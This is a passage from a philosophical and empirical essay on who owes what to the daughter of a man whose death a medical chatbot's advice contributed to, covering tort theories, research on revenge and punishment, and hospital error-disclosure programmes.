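Darwall and Darwall also use this idea against two rival views. Arthur Ripstein defends a theory of corrective justice, based on Kant, in which a victim keeps the right to what the wrongdoer took and a remedy restores it. Darwall and Darwall object that on Kant's account a right is only a justification for using force. If I take my stolen bicycle back from the thief's garden, the thief cannot complain, but he has not answered to me for the theft. They also object to Zipursky's suggestion that punitive damages let a plaintiff "be vindictive". They argue that revenge returns disrespect for disrespect, whereas someone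 who demands an answer treats the wrongdoer as an equal who can give one.

The man's death complicates this because he had the clearest authority and can no longer use it. The law lets his survivors sue. Darwall and Darwall allow that people close to a victim may have some standing, but not the same standing as the victim. The daughter can settle the lawsuit and forgive the company for what it did to her, but she probably cannot forgive it on her father's behalf.

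### When no one breached a duty

All of these accounts begin with a wrong, and many injuries from medical AI may not involve one. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (2025), draws a strict conclusion from this:

1. Tort law exists to let the victims of legally recognised wrongs hold the wrongdoers to account.
2. A person commits such a wrong only by breaching a duty owed to the victim. An injury is not enough.
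3. A patient who cannot show that a doctor, a company or anyone else breached a duty therefore has no claim in tort.
4. Lawmakers should not create a claim by making companies strictly liable, because that would stretch tort law beyond its principles.
5. A no-fault fund, modelled on the United States programme for vaccine injuries, should pay these patients instead.

The fourth step is open to challenge. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry on tort, describes strict liability as a response to a breached duty. Drivers have a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, but people who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure anyone by blasting, however careful they are. If lawmakers gave the makers of medical chatbots a duty like the blaster's, every patient injured by a chatbot would have suffered a legal wrong and, according to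 the theory of civil recourse, could sue. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, whether or not they were at fault.

Sie could reply that this only relabels bad luck as wrongdoing. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that their theory probably cannot account for the few cases where courts impose liability even though nobody fell below any legal standard. The analogy with dynamite is also imperfect, because the blaster endangers neighbours who gain nothing from the blast, whereas the man chose to consult the chatbot.

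Civil recourse theory does not settle which duties companies have. Goldberg and Zipursky say that judges built the list of torts gradually from widely shared moral norms, but Oberdiek objects that they never show that those norms are justified. Geistfeld likewise argues in *Tort Law and Civil Recourse* that the principle of civil recourse must explain what counts as wrongdoing. To rule out strict liability, Sie needs a further argument that AI companies owe patients reasonable care and no more.

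The fund does not follow from the theory either. Someone with no claim against a wrongdoer may still deserve help, but the reason has to be need, or fairness in sharing the costs of a useful technology. Sie seems to accept this, and presents the fund as a pragmatic solution that "dispenses with theory". *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) makes a similar recommendation, based on the problems that AI advice creates for negligence law.

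### When no one can prove a breach

Sie's third step also fails to distinguish patients who cannot show a breach because there was none from patients who cannot show one that did happen. Sie writes that if a patient cannot show a breach, nobody has committed a tort.

The second group may be large. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), most American states require people who sue a manufacturer to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. Patients struggle to show this when they cannot see how the system works. Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars think proving negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible.

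Goldberg and Zipursky write that those "able to prove" a wrong have the authority to hold the wrongdoer accountable. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok quotes the sentence as the essence of their theory. A daughter who cannot prove her case can still bring the company to court on an allegation, and it may have to disclose documents and give evidence. But if she loses, the company will probably treat the verdict as proof that it did nothing wrong.

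If a state forbids a harmed person to act for herself, and then offers her a lawsuit she cannot win because the company holds all the evidence, it has given her little in return. The argument from Locke therefore seems to support rules requiring companies to keep records and hand them over. It might also support making the company prove that it was careful, as some reformers want.

That second change, shifting the burden of proof, replaces one kind of error with another. Suppose several companies' chatbots have contributed to 100 deaths, 40 of them through carelessness, and no evidence can show which 40. A plaintiff normally has to prove that carelessness is more likely than not. Each family can show only a 40% chance, so all 100 lose, including the 40 whom a company wronged. If the companies have to disprove carelessness, all 100 families win, and courts treat a careful company as a wrongdoer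 in 60 cases. A rule that produces better evidence reduces both kinds of error.

A no-fault fund could pay all 100 families without accusing anyone, and it would take nothing away from them if they could still sue. But if it replaced lawsuits, the 40 wronged families would lose the power to sue, which in Sie's view tort law exists to give them.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2022) proposes that blameless people who helped to develop or use an AI system can volunteer to answer for its harms, and he models this on promising. People can bind themselves by promising because others have an interest in being owed things and in being able to release the person who owes them. Injured people have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, but that interest doesn't create a duty unless someone takes it on, just as my neighbour's wish that I be obliged to paint his house does not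 oblige me to paint it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that these people are already answerable. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this strict answerability because it requires no fault. The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver said that the death had nothing to do with him, and Kiener argues that this is because the driver owes the parents an answer.

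The argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't, that reason still gives me reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. He did everything it required, but the harm happened anyway, and the next best thing now includes answering to the parents.

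Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. A critic could say that the driver who shrugs is heartless but the parents have no right to an explanation from him, much as people may deserve sympathy without being able to demand it. Many philosophers also hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. I find Kiener's account more convincing for a company that chose to sell medical advice to strangers than for an unlucky driver, because the company can expect some of its users to be hurt.

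With AI, strict answerability applies to a great many people. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The software and the tyres both contribute to a crash. Neither Carol nor Dan is at fault, but each is answerable for the whole crash, because contributing to a harm is enough. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. Testers, designers, regulators and executives who contributed are answerable in the same way. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias saw.

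The daughter cannot question several hundred people, and singling out one person who rated the chatbot's answers would be arbitrary. If someone volunteers, she can hold that person answerable without treating them unfairly. Because nobody may volunteer, Kiener suggested in 2022 making answerability a condition of certain jobs. A company could make it part of the job of running its health product, but a press officer who had no part in the product would be a poor substitute.

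A blameless developer would answer the daughter by acknowledging that the chatbot told her father to stay at home and that this contributed to his death. They would tell her how they had tested the chatbot on emergencies, which failures they knew about, what warnings they gave and why they still thought it right to release it. They would make clear that they take her father's death seriously and see themselves as involved in it, and they would take her questions. They might apologise, but should not confess to carelessness that did not occur.

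They would not have to explain why the network produced those particular words, because answerability, in Kiener's sense, concerns people's reasons for acting, not how the network works. A short answer can be enough when the facts are clear. Even if the daughter already knew everything, she would still be entitled to hear the answer from them.

Critics may object that an answer can still leave no one to blame. Kiener replies that once people answer to each other in this way, it is unclear what else blame is needed for, although it may still be appropriate if the answers reveal fault. This reply is less plausible for the careless company than for the careful one, because the careless company's full explanation might amount to admitting that it knew the risk and put revenue first.

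### Who owes what to the daughter

The table applies each view to three versions of the chatbot case. In the third, the company was careless but the daughter cannot prove it.

| View | Careless company | Careful company | Carelessness she cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective justice | The company owes the family repair, even if nobody sues | It owes nothing, unless it had a duty not to injure users at all | The company owes the same repair as if she had proof |
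| Civil recourse | It has to answer her lawsuit, and pay if she wins | It may have to answer an allegation, but owes no damages | She can sue but will lose. The state owes her a fair chance to find evidence |
| Darwall's individual authority | It owes her an answer, and she may seek an apology or compensation, or forgive | She has no wrong to complain of | She keeps her standing, but no court will enforce it |
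| Sie's proposal | It owes her damages in tort | The fund pays her, and the company owes nothing | The fund pays her, and nobody answers for the wrong |
| Strict answerability | Those involved owe her an answer that includes the carelessness | They owe her an explanation and an acknowledgement | They owe her an honest answer, which would reveal the carelessness |

The views differ most when the family cannot prove its case. Under corrective justice, the company's reason to pay does not depend on what anyone can show in court. If its managers know they were careless and keep quiet because the family has no evidence, they are withholding something they owe. On Zipursky's account, the company has no legal duty of repair until a court imposes one, so its silence breaches no such duty, though it may still be morally shabby.

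Strict answerability helps the daughter because she can demand an answer without first proving fault. She has to show only that the chatbot contributed to the death and that the people she asks had a duty to guard against such deaths. But Kiener describes a moral duty, and managers who are hiding their carelessness have good reason to ignore it or lie. A legal duty to explain, with penalties for false answers, would help her more.

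### Insurers and settlements

An insurer often pays the damages, and most cases settle before trial. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said in 1897 that "the public really pays the damages" for accidents caused by large businesses, and some companies pass the cost on in their prices. A sceptic can therefore say that the relationship these theories describe between wrongdoer and victim hardly exists. The daughter will deal with a claims department, sign a settlement with no admission of fault, and receive money from an insurer that had no part in her father's death.

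Insurance is less of a problem. Unlike the charity, which was a stranger, an insurer pays on the company's behalf under a contract the company bought. A company can meet a duty to pay through someone else, just as I can repair a window I broke by paying a glazier to replace it.

A claims handler who never worked on the chatbot can send the daughter a cheque but cannot tell her why the company released the chatbot. Darwall and Darwall cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler which suggests that people who bring tort claims often care more about holding someone accountable than about the money. If so, a typical settlement gives many of them money without the accountability they care about more.

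Settlement is less of a problem for civil recourse, since the daughter may give up her power to sue in exchange for money, but how freely she chooses depends on her circumstances. With savings and a good lawyer, she can hold out for an explanation. The company's lawyers will know that she will probably take the first reasonable offer if she cannot pay for the funeral.

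## Whether punishment satisfies the people who were wronged

After receiving settlement money, the daughter may still want the company to suffer for what it did. Many people who favour punishment also expect it to bring victims relief, or to show others that the victim counts. Psychologists have tested both expectations, though experiments cannot show whether the daughter is right to want the company to suffer. Most of their experiments involve human wrongdoers and small wrongs, such as cheating in a game for a few dollars.

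### Penalties that prevent nothing

Baron and Ritov, in *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (1993), came close to running the test that holds future safety fixed. They asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for companies in imaginary cases where a vaccine or a birth control pill had injured someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safe product. In another, it would make the company more likely to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both.

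Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, describe another test from the same research. The penalty was secret, and the company had insurance and was about to go out of business, so punishing it could not affect what anyone did in future. Participants did not lower the penalty. But Baron and Ritov report that they set higher penalties when the money went to the victim rather than the government. The company loses the same amount either way, so participants cannot have been thinking only about what the company deserved.

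This attitude can make people less safe. In a study by Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, which Schkade and colleagues also describe, people preferred to make companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, rather than spend the same money on far more dangerous waste that a defunct company had left behind.

Schkade and colleagues then ran two studies on an idea from economics. A company that escapes paying for most of the injuries it causes will take too little care unless it pays extra when it gets caught. To correct for this, it should pay the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. If a company causes $200,000 of harm and pays in only one case in ten, it should pay $2 million. Of this, $200,000 is compensation and $1.8 million is punitive damages, the extra sum that a court adds to punish and deter.

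In the first study, 699 jury-eligible people from Phoenix, Arizona, set punitive damages in three cases where a jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. In one case, a five-year-old girl swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills and suffered permanent damage to her breathing. The label promised a childproof cap, but the cap did not meet federal rules. An internal memo had called those rules a waste of money. Participants also read how often companies in such situations end up paying. The middle column below shows the awards under the economists' formula, and the last column shows the participants' average awards, which the researchers calculated on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous awards would not dominate.

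| Chance that the company has to pay | Punitive damages under the formula | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |

Under the formula, the award in the top row should be about 25 times the award in the bottom row. The actual award in the top row was slightly lower than the one in the bottom row, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Exxon paid for this study, though the researchers say the company bears no responsibility for their analysis.

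The second study tested the idea directly on 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economics of deterrence. In one question, a judge cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against a grotesquely reckless employer because the injured worker was certain to be compensated. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. In the other, the tax authority had too few agents in Utah and proposed to make up for it with higher penalties there. Of the students, 75% disagreed with the proposal.

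These results are fairly convincing evidence that people do not set penalties by calculating what will prevent the most harm, but weaker evidence that people want punishment even when they fully believe it will prevent nothing. Some of the Phoenix participants may not have seen why the chance of paying mattered, and the students may have objected to treating Utah's taxpayers worse than California's. Only the secret penalty against the closing company rules out prevention altogether, and participants may have found that hard to keep in mind.

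Victims also want to punish less when they can be compensated. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants who had lost money to another person showed little desire to punish once they had received enough compensation. Even when they could take away everything the other person had gained, they mostly compensated themselves and punished rather lightly. Compensation may work less well as a substitute for the daughter, because it can fully replace lost money but can't bring back her father.

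### Punishing and feeling worse

*The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether punishing someone improves the punisher's mood. In the first experiment, 48 students each played a four-player investment game. In each round, players could put money into a common pot, which the experimenters increased by 40% and divided equally. Participants believed they were playing with fellow students, but a computer controlled the other three players. One of the computer-controlled players urged everyone to invest and then stopped investing herself. She earned $5.59, while the participants averaged $2.51.

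Some participants could then fine the other players, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away. A comparison group never heard about fines. The rest imagined being able to impose fines and predicted how they would feel. The researchers excluded three people who had cheated more than the computer's cheat, which left 15 in each group. Fourteen of the 15 people who could impose fines did so.

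On a mood scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), the group that could punish averaged 3.52 and the comparison group 4.79. That gap is more than one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. People who only imagined punishing had predicted 4.53. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers were also thinking about the cheat more than the comparison group was (4.33 against 2.67 on another seven-point scale), and the researchers suggest that this kept their anger going. Yet all 15 punishers believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish.

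A later experiment with 75 students added a group who watched another player impose the fine. Punishers again felt worse than people who had not been told about fines (3.74 against 4.58). The watchers averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from 4.58.

The daughter's position is closer to that of the watchers, because a court or regulator would punish the company for her. Punishment brought the watchers neither relief nor distress, but the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect either way. The comparison also fits her situation poorly, because people who never heard about fines did not have to accept a decision against one. The daughter knows that the state can punish companies, and if a prosecutor refuses to act, she will have to live with the refusal. Carlsmith and colleagues did not test how people feel after such a refusal.

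They also measured mood, which can differ from a sense of justice. A mother may leave a murder trial exhausted and miserable and still be glad that the court convicted her son's killer.

Other researchers have found that revenge can feel good. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a game in which one player repeatedly blasted the participant with loud noise. Participants then tried to choose a player to punish, but on some trials a computer secretly chose for them, so the researchers could compare reactions to punishing the bully and punishing someone else. According to the German science news service idw, people who wanted revenge felt more positive after taking it, but in a follow-up they reacted even more positively when nobody was punished. The researchers, Andreas Eder and Vanessa Mitschke, concluded that revenge is "neither wholly sweet nor wholly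 bitter".

### When the wrongdoer takes in the message

The cheat in the investment game never responded to her fine, so the people who punished her could not tell whether she understood why she had been fined. This may have mattered a great deal, because the main aim of revenge is often to make the wrongdoer recognise the wrong and what he owes the person he hurt, according to Adam Smith, quoted by Jarrett (2011) in *What makes revenge sweet?*

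Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, tested whether victims only want to see the offender suffer, in which case his bad luck should satisfy them as well as revenge does. They varied whether an offender suffered through the participant's revenge or through fate, and whether he signalled that he understood the cause. They measured satisfaction indirectly, by how readily participants recognised words related to aggression, because such words should come to mind less easily once someone has achieved an aggressive goal. Participants showed more sign of having achieved their goal when they had taken revenge and the offender understood why. However, a person could also stop thinking about aggression because she has given up.

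*Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) measured satisfaction with justice more directly. Its three studies varied what victims heard back from the offenders they had punished. Victims were most satisfied when the offender acknowledged that they had meant to punish him and showed that his attitude to such wrongdoing had improved. When participants knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment, they predicted their own satisfaction accurately, unlike the participants in the investment game. So people may be quite good at judging what would satisfy them if they know how the offender will respond.

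But perhaps the offender's change of heart would have satisfied victims without any punishment. Hechler, Funk and Kessler (2023), in *Not revenge, but change is sweet*, examined the effects of change and punishment separately in three studies with 824 participants. Victims felt more strongly that justice had been done when the offender changed, and this was equally true whether or not anyone had punished him. Punishment alone made victims feel more powerful in the second study, but this result did not replicate in the third.

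This result is awkward for anyone who defends punishment as a service to victims. If victims are just as satisfied when an offender changes unprompted, punishment is at most one way to bring about that change. A defender could reply that few offenders outside a laboratory change unprompted, and that victims may find a change more credible when the offender has had to give something up for it. In both replies, punishment is useful for producing or proving a change, which is a more modest role than satisfying victims by itself.

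Feeling powerful seems to matter in its own right. *Victims need more than power* (Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,134 people, four using imagined scenarios and two in which people recalled real wrongs. A sense of power and a moral change in the offender each added to victims' satisfaction and their willingness to reconcile. Messages that signalled moral change had a stronger effect than those that signalled power, according to Fischer and colleagues' own account of the work.

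One experiment gives more support to the idea that victims want to see suffering. Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer, in *What stops revenge taking?* (2020), compared how harshly participants punished an opponent before and after seeing the opponent's reaction. Participants reduced the punishment most when the opponent appeared to be in pain. Sadness and words that conveyed suffering had no such effect. However, those words expressed no understanding of the wrong. A person may also stop punishing out of pity without feeling that justice has been done.

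### How other people see the victim

Even if punishment does little for a victim's mood, it might change how other people treat her. Jean Hampton's theory that punishment reasserts the victim's worth suggests this effect. Bilz (2016), in *Testing the Expressive Theory of Punishment*, looked for it in three experiments on crimes ranging from rape to theft. Punishing the offender raised the victim's standing in the community, and failing to punish lowered it.

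This gives the daughter a reason to want the company punished that doesn't depend on her feelings. If the authorities do nothing, people may think less of her father or assume he was foolish to trust a chatbot. But the finding does not show that they would be right to. A neighbour who respects a rape victim less because a court acquitted her attacker is making a moral mistake, and correcting the neighbour would be better than relying on convictions. Until someone does, the victim suffers for the mistake. The finding also has little bearing on a victim whose case nobody hears about.

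Punishment by others may also affect how victims see their place in the group. Hechler and Posten (2026), in *You Are Not Alone*, report that punishment by third parties makes victims feel more powerful. The abstract *Third-party Punishment Victim Empowerment* describes five preregistered experiments on the same subject. The effect was larger when the whole group punished the offender than when one individual did. The researchers think punishment confirms that the offender broke a rule the group still holds, and that the victim still belongs to the group. On this evidence, the daughter might gain something from a public prosecution that she could not get by punishing the company herself.

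### Victims of real crimes

A father's death differs from an unfair game in how long it affects the person wronged, as well as in the size of the loss. The students' mood improved within ten minutes while they wrote about a typical day, and most of them would never meet the cheat again. The daughter's loss is permanent, and a trial could occupy years of her life. Experiments with small wrongs can show which features of a response matter, because researchers can change one feature at a time, but they are a poor guide to how much those features would matter to someone in grief.

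A few studies of crime victims help to fill this gap. McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, screened 3,689 records and found only 14 studies that met their criteria, all from Western countries. Three examined how severely victims thought the offender had been punished. In two of these, victims who considered the punishment more severe felt less vengeful, but in one of them the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The third found no link several years after the trial.

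The study closest to the daughter's case is of people bereaved by homicide. Their desire for revenge did not depend on whether the authorities had found, convicted or discharged the offender. If a conviction reliably brought relief, one would expect at least some difference.

Acknowledgement did no better than punishment at reducing victims' desire for revenge. In the one study that examined it, several years later, victims whose offender had admitted the wrong wanted revenge as much as other victims did. That conflicts with the laboratory results, unless acknowledgement helps at first and the effect fades. Victims who were more satisfied with their compensation felt less vengeful years after the trial, but only one study looked at this. The most reliable evidence comes from four randomised trials, in which victims who met their offenders wanted violent revenge less.

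Apart from those trials, most of the studies questioned victims only once, so they cannot show what caused what. A victim with severe symptoms, for example, may see any sentence as too light. Wanting revenge less is also different from believing that justice has been done. Someone may have given up on revenge and still think that the court let the offender off.

### What a company would have to do

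In most of the experiments the offender was one person, who could acknowledge the wrong in a sentence or two. If the careless company pays a fine and announces that it disagrees with the ruling, the daughter learns that it has rejected the message. She would learn little from the company retraining the chatbot to recognise sepsis, because a company that regarded the death as pure bad luck would do the same.

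On Anderson and Pildes' account of group attitudes, a company can change its attitude if its members jointly commit to a different one. The executives responsible for the chatbot would have to agree that they were wrong to treat missed emergencies as only a threat to the company's reputation, and base later decisions on that judgment. They could tell the daughter which people approved the release, what those people knew and why the decision was wrong. They could also give staff doctors the authority to stop a future release. Because the company profits from seeming sorry, she has more reason to believe a change is sincere if it costs the company money or if the company makes it before a court orders it to.

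By then, the people who made the decision may have left. *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet* (2018) reports three studies of revenge against someone other than the original offender. People were more willing to take such revenge when the offender's group seemed to be a single unit. A company with one name and logo probably looks like a single unit to an outsider, so the daughter may think it fair to punish it even after its managers have changed. The new managers can acknowledge what their predecessors did, but she may reasonably doubt that the people who wronged her father have learned anything.

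She may also gain less from punishing a company than an assault victim gains from punishing the attacker. *When transgressors intend to cause harm* (2020) combined an experiment on 381 people with a study of 251 people's memories of being wronged. Revenge made people feel more powerful when the offender had clearly intended the harm. Neither company intended anyone to die, and the careful one did nothing wrong, so it has nothing to have a change of heart about.

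It is also unclear how much of victims' satisfaction depends on making other people safer. Victims may want an offender to change so that he does not harm someone else. In experiments, an offender who changes usually promises to behave better as well as to think differently, so the results do not separate concern for others from a wish to have the wrong recognised. Suppose the company has left the health business for good, and its retired chief executive writes to the daughter that he was wrong to release the chatbot. The letter makes nobody safer, so if she still values it, she values the recognition. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the offender will never again be able to harm anyone, and then varying whether he admits he was wrong.

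## Explanation, admission and apology after medical error

Hospitals regularly have to decide what to tell patients they have injured by mistake, and researchers have studied what those patients want and what happens when hospitals are open with them. Because the injuries are real and often serious, this evidence fits the daughter's imagined situation better than evidence from games played for a few dollars.

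The harm also comes about in a similar way. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that most harm to patients happens when teams run into failures of the system around them, not because of one person's actions. Hardly anyone involved wants to hurt the patient. The hospital employs the experts and keeps the records, while a patient who was under anaesthetic may not know that somebody made a mistake. The daughter is a little better off because she has the conversation on her father's phone, but she cannot see what the company knew about missed emergencies or how it tested the chatbot.

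The comparison with medical error is weaker when it comes to explanation. A doctor who sent a patient home can usually say what she was thinking, even if her memory is unreliable, but nobody may be able to explain why a neural network produced a particular reply.

### What injured patients ask for

In 1994, the British psychologist Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 patients and relatives who were suing over medical care. More than 70% had suffered serious and lasting effects on their work, social life or family relationships. Their four main reasons for suing were to prevent similar incidents, to find out how and why the injury happened, to get compensation, and to make the staff or the organisation account for what they had done. Many had already received an explanation, but they considered fewer than 15% of these satisfactory.

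*Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) reports that 37% of the people in Vincent's survey said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology, and 14% said an admission of negligence would have been enough. We can't infer from these figures how many lawsuits an apology would prevent, because people may misjudge what they would have done. Everyone in the survey was also already suing, which is unusual. *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim for clinical negligence* (Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) cites an official estimate that only 4% of patients harmed in England's National Health Service make a claim.

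More recent interviews suggest a similar mixture of motives. In *Humanizing processes after harm part 1* (2025), patients and relatives describe suing as a last resort that they hoped would finally make someone listen and answer their questions. One relative said the family would have been annoyed by an immediate admission but would have "got past it".

For *Patients' and physicians' attitudes regarding the disclosure of medical errors*, Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2003) held 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors. The patients wanted to know about every harmful error, including what happened, why, what the hospital would do about the consequences, and how it would prevent a repeat. They also wanted an apology. The doctors agreed that they should disclose harmful errors, but they often described the event without saying that it was an error, why it happened or how they would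 prevent another. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that his blood sugar had fallen dangerously low, but not that a nurse had misread the insulin dose.

The doctors were afraid that an apology would create legal liability. Gallagher explains in the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003) that patients took the lack of an apology to mean the doctor did not recognise how upsetting the error had been.

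*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* cites a survey of 1,500 members of an American health plan, in which 98.8% wanted to be told about an error as soon as staff discovered it. It is less clear how much an apology matters compared with practical help. Assame and colleagues report two surveys of the English public about the most appropriate response to severe harm. The share choosing an apology and explanation fell from 45% in 2001 to 15% in 2013, while the share choosing financial compensation rose from 15% to 18% and the share choosing support in dealing with the consequences rose from 5% to 35%. The researchers did not investigate why. Someone who chooses support may still want an explanation, so the surveys show only that people ranked apology lower.

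Many patients say they want to protect others, but preventing a repeat of an error is different from telling the injured patient about it. If a hospital corrects a confusing drug label after an injury, future patients are equally safe whether or not it tells the injured patient. If she still has reason to want to be told, then part of what she wants has value beyond safety.

### How a disclosure programme works

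Some hospitals have set up disclosure programmes, which American hospitals usually call communication-and-resolution programmes. The details vary, but they typically work like this:

1. Someone reports that a patient has been hurt. In Michigan this can be a member of staff, the patient, a relative or a lawyer.
2. Staff tell the patient or family what they know so far, which may not include the cause.
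3. The hospital investigates. Its investigators ask what happened, whether the care caused the injury, and whether the care was good enough.
4. The hospital explains its findings to the patient.
5. If poor care caused the harm, the hospital apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If the care was reasonable, it explains why it thinks so and usually offers no compensation.
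6. The hospital uses what it learned to make care safer, and ideally tells the patient what it changed.

*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* emphasises that investigators are supposed to judge the quality of the care, not the hospital's chances in court. This matters to patients who have a good complaint but little evidence. If the chatbot company followed the same rule, it would have to tell the daughter about its carelessness even if she could never have proved it.

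The hospital investigates itself. When it tells a patient that her care was reasonable, she has to trust people who save money by reaching that conclusion, so she may need a lawyer or an independent expert even when the hospital is being honest.

### What the hospitals gained

The University of Michigan's hospitals introduced a programme for disclosing medical errors in 2001. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). The table shows what changed.

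| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Legal costs per $1,000 of hospital revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 |
| Patient compensation per $1,000 of hospital revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| Share of closed claims that led to a payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

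The programme may not have caused all of this. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, possibly because the state had capped some damages in 1994. Total costs did come in about 39% below what the hospitals' actuaries had predicted for 2003 to 2008. Still, these results are much stronger evidence that openness does not ruin a hospital than that it saves money.

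Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed a similar programme in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2015 (*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*). Duff-Brown (2017) gives details for Stanford Medicine (*In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to increase...*). The hospitals reviewed 989 events, of which 5% led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. The median compensation payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients across the country who won malpractice suits in 2015. That comparison is not very informative, because patients who win in court may have worse injuries. Several insurers helped to fund the study.

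*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted the programme with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the adopting hospitals, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. These results are less impressive than Michigan's, but more reliable because the study had a comparison group.

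### What the patients gained

Fewer lawsuits and lower costs benefit the hospital. A patient might drop a claim because an honest explanation satisfied her, or because a friendly risk manager persuaded her to accept too little, and the hospital's accounts would look the same in either case.

In Michigan, the average liability bill fell by $11.13 per $1,000 of revenue, and nearly nine-tenths of that saving ($9.74) came from paying patients less. The number of paid claims fell from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations, including safer care and patients who no longer wanted money once they had an honest answer, but they also acknowledge that the hospitals may not have disclosed every error. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The clear gain for patients was that claims closed about five months sooner.

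Moore, Bismark and Mello (2017), in *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury*, interviewed 30 patients and relatives and 10 staff at three American hospitals with such programmes. Of the 30, 18 described the experience as positive overall and 18 were still receiving care at the hospital. Patients and relatives were most satisfied when staff were empathetic and did not treat them as opponents, including when negotiating over money. They felt a strong need to be heard and expected the doctor in charge to listen without interrupting.

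The programmes often failed to deliver other things that patients wanted. Only 16 of the 30 thought the compensation adequate, and 17 said the hospital had not been forthcoming enough in offering it. Patients badly wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a repeat, but 24 of the 30 had heard nothing about it. Telling them would have cost the hospital little money. Most of those interviewed, including staff, also thought it helped to have the patient's lawyer in the discussions, so patients still needed someone on their side even when the hospital was open with them.

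We can't tell from these interviews whether the same patients would have been less happy without a programme. The researchers also invited only people who could no longer sue, and 27 of the patients had received compensation for an error. Most people in disclosure programmes are in a different position. In Massachusetts, only 9% of events qualified for compensation, and in about three-quarters the hospital decided that the care had met the proper standard. Mello told Duff-Brown that the programmes more often encourage communication about injuries that did not involve an error. Hospitals therefore already regularly explain serious harms without admitting fault, as the careful chatbot company would have to do. There is much less evidence on how patients receive those explanations.

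Some evidence suggests that talking openly about a medical error helps people recover. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, found that 50% of people who had received no communication after an error were still angry years later, compared with 7% of those who had been able to discuss it openly with staff. Communication may not explain all of this gap, because staff probably find it easier to talk openly about less serious errors and with patients who are less angry to begin with.

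### Sympathy and admission of fault

A hospital lawyer may let a doctor say she is sorry the patient is in pain, but not that she caused the pain. Robbennolt tested whether the difference matters to the injured person. In her experiment, 145 university employees imagined that a neighbour who was cycling fast and reaching for a water bottle had run into them, leaving them with a broken arm that needed surgery. They all considered the same settlement offer, which covered their out-of-pocket costs.

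Some participants read that the cyclist had not apologised. Others read that she was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would soon feel better. In a third version, she also said that the accident was "all my fault" and that she had been going too fast without watching where she was going. The ratings in the last two columns run from 1 to 5.

| What the cyclist said | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure | Offer makes up for the injury | Cyclist will be careful in future |
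|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% | 2.52 | 3.50 |
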